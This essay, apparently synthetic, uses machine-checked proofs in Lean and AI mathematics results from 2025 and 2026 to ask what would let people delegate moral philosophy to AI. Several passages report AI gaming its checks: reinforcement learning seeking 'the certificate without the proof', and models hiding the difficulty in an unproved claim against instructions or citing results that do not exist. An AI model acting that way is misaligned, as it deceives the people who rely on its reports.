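# What AI-Assisted Mathematics Teaches About AI-Assisted Moral Philosophy

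## How a proof is checked by machine and how a moral argument is judged

In 2025 and 2026 AI systems produced a large amount of new mathematics, and mathematicians accepted much of it because separate programs, called proof assistants, had checked the proofs. A proof assistant checks a proof the same way whether a professor or a machine wrote it. Moral philosophy has nothing like this. Some people still hope that AI will do for ethics what it has done for mathematics, but whenever AI does intellectual work that people cannot easily redo, the question arises of what entitles them to rely on it.

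Researchers faced a milder version of the question long before AI. No mathematician can personally verify every result that new work builds on. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck". Mathematicians rely on papers from people they know and journals they trust, but this helps little with a long AI-generated proof that no person has read.

The question arises for ethics because some writers want to leave hard questions of value to later AI systems. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) that most high-stakes decisions should eventually go to AI systems that weigh moral arguments and change their priorities in response. People would first need strong evidence that the systems have no hidden aims, and would need to have seen them decide well where less is at stake. Part of the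 reason for handing off these decisions is that very large ones may depend on unsettled philosophical disputes. One such dispute is in population ethics, which studies how to compare outcomes that differ in how many people exist and how well off they are. Totalists rank outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare. Critical-level theorists count an extra life as an improvement only if its welfare exceeds some threshold. A future with an enormous number of lives just below that threshold could be close to ideal for totalists but bad for critical-level theorists.

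Bentham's Bulldog expects that people might not believe an AI system that announced which view was correct, and sees this as a reason to let such systems decide rather than only advise. But disbelief could be sensible if people could not tell a correct answer from a persuasive wrong one. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are more guarded about delegation in general. They think a superintelligent AI with the right aims could meet some, but not all, of the challenges of very fast technological change.

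### A statement, a proof and a kernel

About a century ago the mathematician David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements. If the list already contains A and "A implies B", the next line may be B. Nesterov (2026) recalls this definition in *Can AI truly prove anything?* and knows of no mathematician who ever tried to submit a paper written that way. Real papers leave out steps that an expert can supply, and referees decide whether the gaps are harmless.

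A proof assistant makes the full-length version practical. Its users write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and the program checks every step against the rules of logic. Rewriting an ordinary proof in such a language is called formalisation, and it used to be very slow. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) puts the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, at about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. AI systems can now do much of this rewriting, which is called autoformalisation, though Hales thinks it became practical only in 2026. The most popular proof assistant among mathematicians is Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Its users have built mathlib, a shared, human-reviewed library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, any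 of which a new proof can cite.

*Lean*, a set of lecture slides (de Moura, 2026), gives a very small example, the claim that 3 is an odd number.

```
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1

theorem three_is_odd : odd 3 :=    -- the statement
  ⟨1, by decide⟩                   -- its proof
```

The first line defines a whole number n as odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k. The next line names and states the theorem. The last line is the proof. It gives 1 as the required k, and `by decide` tells Lean to check the remaining arithmetic, 3 = 2 × 1 + 1. If the proof gave 2 instead, the right-hand side would be 5 and Lean would reject the proof.

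The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, makes the final check of a proof. Lean treats a statement as a type, roughly a category of object, and a proof as an object of that type. The kernel goes through the proof and rejects it if even one step is wrong. Otherwise, it works out which statement the proof establishes and accepts the proof if that statement matches the one the author wrote.

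Most theorems take more than arithmetic to prove. To show that the square of every odd number is odd, the author starts with an arbitrary odd number, 2k + 1, and has to write its square as twice a whole number plus 1. Since (2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, that whole number is 2k² + 2k. In Lean, the author writes the proof with a few commands, called tactics, each of which reduces what is left to show. The finished proof covers infinitely many numbers, which checking examples could not do.

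### Why an untrusted author does no harm

Tactics can be long and full of bugs, and an AI system that chooses them can be unreliable. In ordinary use this does not affect the verdict, because tactics only produce a proof, which the kernel then checks from scratch. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing a kernel, calls this design by its usual name, the de Bruijn criterion. A bad search may leave the user with no proof or one that fails, but it cannot produce a false theorem if the kernel is correct and the logic behind it is consistent. Because the kernel is small, programmers can write rival versions of it. The Lean Kernel Arena compares these on invalid proofs that they should reject and valid ones that they should accept.

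A cheat could instead attack the surrounding software, for example by changing the notation so that a theorem no longer means what it appears to mean. For such cases, *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, recommends keeping the statement and the proof in separate files. Someone trustworthy writes the "challenge" file, which contains the definitions and statements but leaves every proof blank. The untrusted author supplies the "solution" file. A tool then confirms that the statements in the two files match exactly, that several independently written kernels accept the proofs, and that the proofs use no axioms outside an agreed list. Lean's developers class unreviewed AI-written proofs as potentially malicious. To explain why this caution makes sense, De Moura quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding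 it for success, is very good at finding ways to get the certificate without the proof.

People still have one task, which is to read the formal statement and confirm that it matches what they meant. This is why de Moura calls the statement the "trust anchor". Learning to do this can take little training. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026), who had little programming experience, found about ten hours of Lean classes enough to check with confidence that AI had correctly formalised Taylor's own research papers.

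Machine checking is useful because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, illustrate the gap with a Sudoku puzzle, which may take a long time to solve but only seconds to check once the grid is full. The most famous open problem in computer science, P versus NP, is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most computer scientists believe that it cannot, though by late November 2026 nobody had published a proof either way. The gap is clear in practice with Lean. De Moura wrote a simple three-line program and asked an AI system for an optimised version and a proof that the two always give the same result. The answer was 70 lines long. A person needed to understand only the short program and the claim that the two agree, because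 the kernel checked the rest.

Lean certifies only that a proof is correct. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician interviewed by the Simons Foundation, points out that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, and that mathematicians still have to decide which theorems are interesting.

### How philosophers test a moral claim

Philosophers, too, separate the question whether an argument hangs together from the question whether to believe its conclusion. Take Ann, who has promised to meet a friend for lunch and is thinking of not going:

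1. Breaking a promise is always wrong.
2. Skipping lunch would break a promise.
3. So skipping lunch would be wrong.

This argument is valid, which means that its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not they are true. Validity alone gives nobody a reason to accept the conclusion. If the premises are also all true, the argument is sound, and its conclusion must be true.

Lean can check the validity of Ann's argument without difficulty:

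```
theorem skipping_is_wrong
    (Act : Type) (breaksPromise wrong : Act → Prop)
    (skipLunch : Act)
    (premise1 : ∀ a, breaksPromise a → wrong a)
    (premise2 : breaksPromise skipLunch) :
    wrong skipLunch :=
  premise1 skipLunch premise2
```

The opening lines introduce a collection of acts, two properties that an act may have, and one particular act. The two premises (the symbol ∀ means "for every") and the conclusion follow. The last line is the proof, which applies the first premise to the case described in the second. The kernel accepts the proof, but the theorem is conditional: if both premises hold, skipping lunch is wrong. The word `wrong` is only a label here, and the kernel would still accept the proof if `admirable` replaced it throughout. Declaring the premises as axioms would remove the "if", but the theorem would still hold only relative to them, and both would appear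 in the list of axioms that Lean can produce for any theorem.

Suppose Ann's friend starts from the same first premise, that breaking a promise is wrong, and infers that staying late at the office cannot be wrong because it breaks no promise. This inference is faulty because the premise does not rule out other kinds of wrongdoing, so there is no proof of it for the kernel to accept.

Whether the premises are true is a separate question. The second depends partly on what Ann said and partly on how to interpret it, since she may have said only "perhaps Thursday". The first is a general moral principle. Philosophers test such principles by looking for counterexamples, often using thought experiments, which are invented cases that highlight one feature of a problem. If Ann passes a child drowning in a pond on her way to lunch, and cannot both save the child and keep her promise, nearly everyone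 judges that she should save the child. If they are right, breaking a promise is sometimes not wrong, and the first premise is false.

One exception refutes a claim about all promises, just as one exception refutes a claim about all numbers. A mathematician can establish the exception by writing the number down and doing the calculation, but Ann's case has force only for someone who shares the judgement about it. A strict defender of promises could accept the unwelcome verdict to keep the principle, which philosophers call "biting the bullet". Consider three claims: that breaking a promise is always wrong, that leaving the friend waiting breaks one, and that leaving the friend waiting to save the child is not wrong. A machine can confirm that these contradict each other, but the contradiction does not determine which of them to give up.

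The usual way of deciding is reflective equilibrium, a method proposed by the political philosopher John Rawls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* ranks it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. It starts from considered judgements, which people make when they are reasonably well informed, calm, and have nothing to gain from the answer. The philosopher then looks for principles that would account for these judgements and extend them to new cases. Where a principle and a judgement clash, the philosopher revises one or the other, and continues until they fit. Ann might keep her judgement about the child and weaken her principle: breaking a promise is wrong unless keeping it would mean sacrificing something far more important. Her original argument then needs an extra premise, that nothing far more important is at stake. The new principle also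 has problem cases, such as a promise that a robber extracts at gunpoint.

Philosophers test and revise whole theories in the same way. According to the principle of utility, the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Critics ask about a sheriff who could stop a deadly riot by hanging an innocent man. Some utilitarians reply that the hanging would be right if the facts were as described. Others amend the theory to evaluate general rules instead of single acts, and critics then test the amended theory against new cases. Rawls wanted the search to include every principle that a person's judgements might plausibly conform to, along with all the relevant arguments, but doubted that anyone could complete it. Background theories also count, from psychology and economics to views about what makes someone the same person over time.

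Two careful people using reflective equilibrium can start with different judgements, or resolve the same conflict differently, and each reach an equilibrium. A judgement can also be confidently held, meet every condition for a considered judgement, and still be badly mistaken. Some philosophers would therefore accept only judgements that already have a justification. Most defenders of the method reject this restriction because they think what counts as a justification is one of the things to be settled in the process. Users of Lean, by contrast, settle the rules of inference and the permitted axioms before anyone submits a proof.

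## What AI achieved in mathematics and what the checker contributed

In July 2025 several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) treats that summer as the tipping point, although Olympiad problems, unlike research problems, have known answers. By the end of 2026 AI was solving research problems faster than mathematicians could read the solutions. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. Mentions are a rough measure of importance, but no plausible change to the ranking would eliminate such a large jump.

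People could hand some of this work to AI because Lean checked the results, but that explanation doesn't fit every result. Whether it fits depends largely on whether Lean was used during the search, after it, or not at all.

### Searching with Lean in the loop

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a large study, mostly by researchers at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, in which Lean was part of the search from the start. The researchers tried their system on two collections of open problems. One consists of questions posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. The other comes from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public catalogue of number sequences and conjectures about them.

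Each run begins with a Lean file that states the problem and has Lean's placeholder, `sorry`, where the proof should go. A language model edits the file and Lean tries to compile it. If compilation fails, the model uses Lean's error message to edit the file again. The model can also split the problem into smaller claims and temporarily leave `sorry` in place of some of their proofs. If a round of edits ends with gaps remaining, the model adds a comment recording its findings, and the next round starts from the edited file. The search succeeds when the proof compiles with no `sorry` left and a validator confirms that the problem statement hasn't changed.

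Erdős problem 125 illustrates the process. It concerns two sets: the whole numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0s and 1s, and those whose base-4 digits are all 0s and 1s. The question, open since 1996, was whether the sums of one number from each set make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers, however far one counts. The model guessed that they don't and wrote several smaller claims that would together prove it. It passed these to AlphaProof, an older DeepMind system that searches for Lean proofs, which proved all but one. The model then broke the remaining claim into three simpler ones. The first was that some powers of 3 come very close to powers of 4, which makes the gaps in the two sets line up. After a few more edits, AlphaProof proved everything that was left.

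The strongest version of the system attempted all 353 Erdős problems that had a Lean statement at the time, with up to 3,000 rounds on each, and solved nine. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years. A model also wrote Lean statements for 492 OEIS conjectures. To guard against mistakes in these statements, the system first had to prove that each formal definition produced the right opening terms of its sequence. Forty-four proofs passed a manual review of whether the statement was right and the result was new.

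Tsoukalas and colleagues put the cost at a few hundred dollars per solved Erdős problem, but this excludes failed searches. If each failed search cost as much as a successful one, including them would make the cost per solution about 40 times higher, or more than $10,000. Failed searches probably cost more than successful ones, since they ran until they hit the limit.

The strongest version kept a shared pool of partial proofs, which a cheaper model ranked by how promising they looked, and it could call on AlphaProof. The basic version ran many independent copies of the loop, each with only the language model and Lean. Given 100 attempts at each of the nine problems the strongest version had solved, the basic version solved all nine. The strongest version was two to five times cheaper on two of them, including number 125, but cost about twice as much on most of the others. This comparison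 is a little unfair to the strongest version, which had to find those nine among 353 problems. Nobody ran the basic version on the other 344, so it might have solved some of those too.

The loop depends heavily on the model inside it. The basic version solved none of the nine when smaller models replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, and AlphaProof alone also solved none. *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (Adamczewski, 2026) reports that the best model had settled 147 of the same 492 OEIS conjectures by August 2026. The accompanying paper, *OEIS Open* (2026), describes a much simpler agent than DeepMind's, with a spending cap of $50 per conjecture. The two counts are not exactly comparable, because DeepMind's left out proofs that failed the manual review. Still, Lean was the checker both times, and most of the gain must have come from better models.

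### Results by the hundred

The results that drew the most attention came from OpenAI. In August 2026, the company published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Each advance solved a long-standing problem or made substantial progress on one. In September, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up", or predict infinite speeds. Scientific American wrote that the proof's Lean certificate "all but guarantees its correctness".

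On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly converts this to between $100 and $1,000, and notes that OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so the success rate was around 9%. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

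One of the most striking results concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals 0) determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros all lie in a vertical strip, and the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved, was that they all lie on its centre line. Until October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in slivers along the strip's edges that narrow with height. OpenAI's model ruled them out in the outer eighth of the strip on each side. This took more than the standard procedure, so the three-hour average is little guide to how long it took. The result came with a Lean proof, whose statement is nine lines long and uses mathlib's own definition of the zeta function.

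Leech and colleagues found a complete Lean certificate for only 42% of the results in the release. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), puts the share of papers with at least some Lean code at around 45%, and in some of those the code does not cover the main theorem. OpenAI withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. Another 14 proofs needed repairs within days, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for mathematics at this level. Some of the papers also depend on others in the release. For example, one paper extends a famous negative answer about whole-number solutions of equations to solutions in fractions. Its proof uses two other new results from the release, and a mistake in either would leave the extension unproved.

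### Two proofs that run to millions of lines

In August 2026 Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic, formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Nobody doubted the theorem, because Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995. Claude followed a simplified version of that proof and wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Anthropic reports that dozens of copies of Claude worked together for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines, with only occasional high-level instructions from a person. Formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture had taken people about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines.

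The line counts exaggerate the difference. By Anthropic's count, about 2.5 million of the 13 million lines are generated boilerplate, and mathlib would not accept the rest in its current form. But human labour did fall, and mathematicians quickly got used to it. A week after the announcement, Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, said it had "hardly caused a stir".

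On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude over months of repeated, expert-guided work. The release consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

A day later the people who maintain Lean and mathlib certified the proof. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves exactly matches mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and number theorists had already vetted that statement. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages,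 then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent.

### Three jobs for one checker

Lean's simplest use is to filter out wrong answers. When Tsoukalas and colleagues examined a sample of failed searches, they found that the model often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved helper claim, which restated the problem in slightly different words. It did this even when instructed not to. In other cases, the model left a step unproved, claiming it was an established result in the literature, but the result did not exist. A tired referee might miss either gap in a long paper, but the system rejects any file that contains `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The experts still had to read the formal statements of the nine solved problems to confirm that they matched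 what Erdős meant, but they did not have to read the 344 failures to rule them out.

Without such a filter, people have to check the proofs themselves. A prize offered in 1908 for proving Fermat's Last Theorem drew 621 incorrect attempts in its first year. In February 2026 OpenAI ran a model on ten research-level problems set by experts who had not yet published their solutions, and it shared the model's attempts in prose. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness is hard to establish for such problems without expert review. About half of the ten attempts seemed correct. Google DeepMind's system seemed to solve six of the problems, but experts disagreed about whether one of those solutions was correct.

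Lean can also supply a training signal. Reinforcement learning needs far more graded attempts than mathematicians could mark by hand. In a 2025 chat on the Lean Zulip, a forum for Lean users, Justin Asher described how research groups had AI translate many problems into Lean and then trained a system to search for proofs, since Lean could check whether each attempt worked. Asher compared this with AlphaZero, which mastered the board game Go. The program could learn by playing, without a human judge, because the rules of Go determine who has won.

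AlphaProof is the best-known system of this kind. It searches for a sequence of Lean steps that completes a proof, and during training it received a reward when Lean accepted the proof. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) calls it the pioneering reinforcement-learning agent for Lean and credits it with a silver-medal performance at the 2024 Olympiad.

Lean's verdicts change the model itself when they are used in training, but during a search, such as the loop that DeepMind ran on the Erdős problems, an error message changes only the next attempt. There is good evidence that using Lean during a search helps. Tsoukalas and colleagues credit the success of their basic version partly to feedback from Lean and partly to better language models. Anthropic observes that when Claude works on new results, it seems to test its ideas with partial Lean proofs, much as it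 would with a numerical simulation.

It is less clear how much Lean contributed to training the general models behind the largest results of 2026. On its own, AlphaProof, the specialist model trained with Lean checking its proofs, solved none of the nine Erdős problems, while a general language model with access to Lean solved all nine. The OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad wrote its proofs in prose, and its developers told Scientific American that a team member graded its answers on an internal test set. So a mechanical checker is one good source of training signal for mathematics, but the field's progress does not seem to have depended on it alone.

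For delegation, the most important thing a checker does is let strangers accept a result without trusting its author. The Riemann proof is the clearest case. The author worked for the company that built the model, the company had an obvious interest in the result, and nobody could have read the argument. None of this mattered to the people who ran the checkers. By contrast, specialists had to read the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Wiles first presented in 1993. They had been checking it for two months when a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which took Wiles a year to repair.

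Outsiders may still need powerful hardware to check a proof. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's Fermat proof, he quickly ran out of memory. He told the company that he could not vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For a check to be strictly independent, someone other than the author should own the machine. Dozens of people checked the Riemann proof this way.

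### Proofs that people used before Lean had checked them

Many of the results from these two years reached mathematicians as ordinary prose.

| Result | What the AI work produced first | When Lean came in |
|---|---|---|
| Nine Erdős problems, May 2026 | Lean proofs | Throughout the search |
| Erdős problem 1196, spring 2026 | Less than a page of prose | Afterwards |
| OpenAI's ten results, August 2026 | Prose arguments | Afterwards |
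| OpenAI's October 2026 release | 722 papers in prose | Some code for about 45% of papers |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | A Lean library and no paper | Before release |

Erdős problem 1196 had been unsolved for 60 years when Liam Price, an amateur, pasted only its statement into GPT-5.4 Pro. The model produced a short proof that took a different route from the one Erdős and later mathematicians had followed. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that Jared Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, called it a "Book Proof", after Erdős's name for a proof so elegant that God would have written it down. The AI system for formalising research papers presented in *LeanMarathon* (2026) later turned the result into 3,988 lines of Lean. The formal version removed any remaining doubt, but experts had been able to judge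 the proof without it.

OpenAI worked in the same order in August. According to the company's announcement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, its model first found the arguments for all ten problems, at a total cost of roughly $2,000. People then wrote them up with the model's help, and finally the model formalised them. Also in August, Anthropic did both kinds of checking at the same time for a smaller result about the zeta function. According to Anthropic, two of its mathematicians studied the argument while a colleague and Claude produced a Lean version.

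Prose proofs were usable without Lean mainly because a mathematical proof contains all the evidence for its conclusion. A reader can, in principle, check every step no matter who wrote the proof, whereas a reader of a medical trial has to trust that the patients were real. Mathematicians checked proofs this way long before proof assistants existed.

They also agree remarkably well about what counts as a mistake. Nobody argued that the sign error in the three papers was a matter of opinion. On the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. So AI can help check prose proofs as well as write them, though such reports are useful mainly because other people can check the same page for the problem.

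Familiarity with the methods also helped. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians whose responses appear in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised a favourite technique from two earlier papers in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. An expert who recognises a method knows where to look for weak points and whether the approach could plausibly work, though this does not establish that the proof is correct.

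All of this stops working when proofs become too long, too numerous or too badly written. Physics World reported in May that there were too few qualified people to check what AI was producing. *Those OpenAI Math Results* (Weinberg 2026) reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz found OpenAI's October papers so badly written that she thought nobody could read them without AI help. OpenAI's mathematics advisers said the release began the process of absorbing the work into mathematics.

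The low number of withdrawals from that release is therefore only mildly reassuring. About 400 of the 722 papers had no Lean code. Three of these were withdrawn, which is under 1%, but this counts only the errors that somebody had found by mid-November. The papers with Lean code are also not a random sample, because a false theorem cannot get a valid Lean proof, so at least some of the bad papers would have ended up in the group without one. But a missing Lean proof is only weak evidence of a mistake. Aristotle, a commercial Lean agent, worked for tens of hours on each of the two Erdős papers that LeanMarathon formalised and failed on both, although the theorems were true.

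So Lean made delegation possible for the Riemann proof, which nobody could have accepted without it, and for searches that produce hundreds of failures for every few successes. For a one-page argument, it was a welcome extra check. Several hundred papers fall between these cases. Mathematicians can treat them as probably right and keep testing them, because they know what would show a paper to be wrong.

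The one-page case is the closer parallel for ethics, since moral arguments are also written in prose that people can read for themselves. But a sign error invalidated three of OpenAI's papers, whereas someone defending a moral principle can respond to a counterexample by accepting its counterintuitive implication.

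## What a passed check leaves open, even in mathematics

It is tempting to assume that a paper with Lean code must be correct. It is also tempting, after someone fooled Lean itself in July 2026, to conclude that the code shows very little. Kevin Buzzard, writing on Xena on 12 November 2026, took a position between the two. He thinks Lean code is useful evidence, but only once someone has answered four questions about it:

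1. Does the formal statement match the statement in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

The questions matter most for AI-written code, because it might be that no one has read it. Buzzard did not expect the OpenAI papers to fail on these questions, but nobody had yet worked through them for many of the papers.

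### Does the statement match?

Buzzard illustrates the first question with a Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false. A lightly reworded version has the same flaw:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 2 < n → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In words, if n is greater than 2, then aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. This is false because a, b and c can be any of Lean's natural numbers (ℕ), which include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles it because `def` names a statement without asserting that it is true. Requiring a, b and c to be greater than 0 would fix the statement.

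This mistake would do little harm, because a false statement has no proof for the kernel to accept. Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. Suppose the person repairing the definition also accidentally required c to be smaller than a. Then cⁿ is smaller than aⁿ, so it cannot equal aⁿ + bⁿ, and the theorem takes a few lines to prove. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, but the theorem named `Fermat` would not be Fermat's Last Theorem.

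A mathematician who knows Lean can usually spot such problems by reading the statement. Sometimes the mismatch is obvious. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960. The paper's main result is the full conjecture, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed that the code proved the full conjecture.

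Other statements are hard to check because they depend on long chains of definitions. People have reviewed the definitions already in mathlib, but someone has to write any that are missing first. One proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of mathlib.

The classification of finite simple groups is harder still. Every finite group is built from finite simple groups, much as every whole number above 1 is a product of primes. The theorem states that every finite simple group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. The AI company Axiom announced a Lean proof in 2026. The theorem's statement in Lean is a few lines long, but the file containing it imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, a library of AI-written Lean code. About 5,600 of these lines contain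 the definitions that give the statement its meaning, including those of the sporadic groups, most of which mathlib lacks. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups' definitions carefully.

Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. This makes some sense, though it sounds circular. If the definition of a sporadic group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. The argument is weaker against a definition that is too loose, because adding groups to the list only makes the theorem easier to prove. A sceptic could ask for further theorems about the definitions, such as that each sporadic group has the known number of elements. The file for the Hodge conjecture states the conjecture without proving it, so it lacks even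 the indirect evidence that a proof would provide.

One small audit suggests that mismatches are common when nobody is looking for them. For Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, AI agents used Buzzard's questions to audit the 26 Lean files cited on that AI-written website. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved, and the agents listed another twenty for later correction. In most of those twenty, the file proved an exact result about its own definition, while the page described a result about what the definition was meant to represent. The sample is tiny and AI agents did the reading, so the exact numbers mean little. But nearly all the problems were in how the pages described the proofs, which the kernels could not check.

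### Does the code compile, and what does it prove?

Compiling the code mostly requires a big enough computer, and Buzzard's own was not big enough for Anthropic's Fermat proof. He had put the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because untrusted code could delete files. Whether code compiles can also depend on the version of Lean. Two of Artificial Wasteland's files had stopped compiling under the newest release, and the agents fixed both without changing any theorem.

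Code can compile without proving its main theorem. Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, gives the simplest example:

```
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by
  sorry
```

Lean's placeholder `sorry` closes any goal, even 2 = 3. An author can also add an axiom that assumes the difficult part of the theorem. Lean's command `#print axioms` exposes both by listing everything a theorem assumes. Most mathematics in Lean uses at most three standard axioms, and a reader should ask about any others. An author could also redefine a familiar term somewhere in the imported code. The Lean Language Reference recommends separate challenge and solution files, which guard against this if someone trustworthy wrote the challenge.

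Even then, Lean has checked only the formal proof, which may differ from the one in the paper. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) illustrate this with the true theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 it gives −1, while the original gives 1. When they asked for the argument in Lean, the model returned a proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. This established the theorem, but the written proof was still wrong.

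Bastounis and colleagues found milder mismatches between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four further derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code needs five, because its proof takes a slightly different route. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem, and they do not say that the paper's lemma is wrong, but they argue that the paper still needs ordinary peer review.

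They also argue that no computer program could resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose correctly. This limit applies to translation in general and is little evidence of how often AI mistranslates particular papers. The mismatches matter to a mathematician who wants to use the paper's lemma in new work, since Lean has not checked that lemma, but someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore them.

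### How Lean accepted a false proof

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", written with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and an independently written kernel called nanoda accepted it.

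The disproof was invalid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that it exploited a bug in how the kernel handled some inductive types. An inductive type is one that a user defines by listing the ways to build its members. The natural numbers are the standard example: 0 is a natural number, and adding 1 to a natural number gives another. Definitions can also be nested, as when a tree consists of a list of smaller trees.

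The kernel builds an auxiliary type to process a nested definition. If part of the original definition played no role in building the type's members, the auxiliary type omitted it and the kernel never checked it. An author could put a meaningless expression there and use it to derive a contradiction. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the same trick would have "proved" any statement, including the Collatz conjecture.

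On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short derivation of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later. Ordinary Lean code could not have triggered the bug, because the software that prepares definitions for the kernel catches the bad expression. Kumar's file bypassed that software and sent the definition straight to the kernel. De Moura does not think this excuses the bug. The kernel is supposed to reject bad input wherever it comes from, and someone submitting a malicious proof could bypass the same software.

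Nanoda did check the part that the official kernel had skipped, but it had a different bug that let this expression through. Its developers had fixed that bug a week before the report about Lean, and the disproof had passed only an out-of-date copy. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the earlier report about nanoda.

### What a second kernel adds

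Lawrence Paulson, who helped create Isabelle, another proof assistant, draws a harsher lesson from the episode in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. Some evidence on the other side came two days later, when de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam at OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel, and that it had found several more mistakes. Nanoda caught all of them. Paulson's historical claim may still be true, because the AI system discovered these bugs, not nanoda, but nanoda would have rejected any false proof that relied on them.

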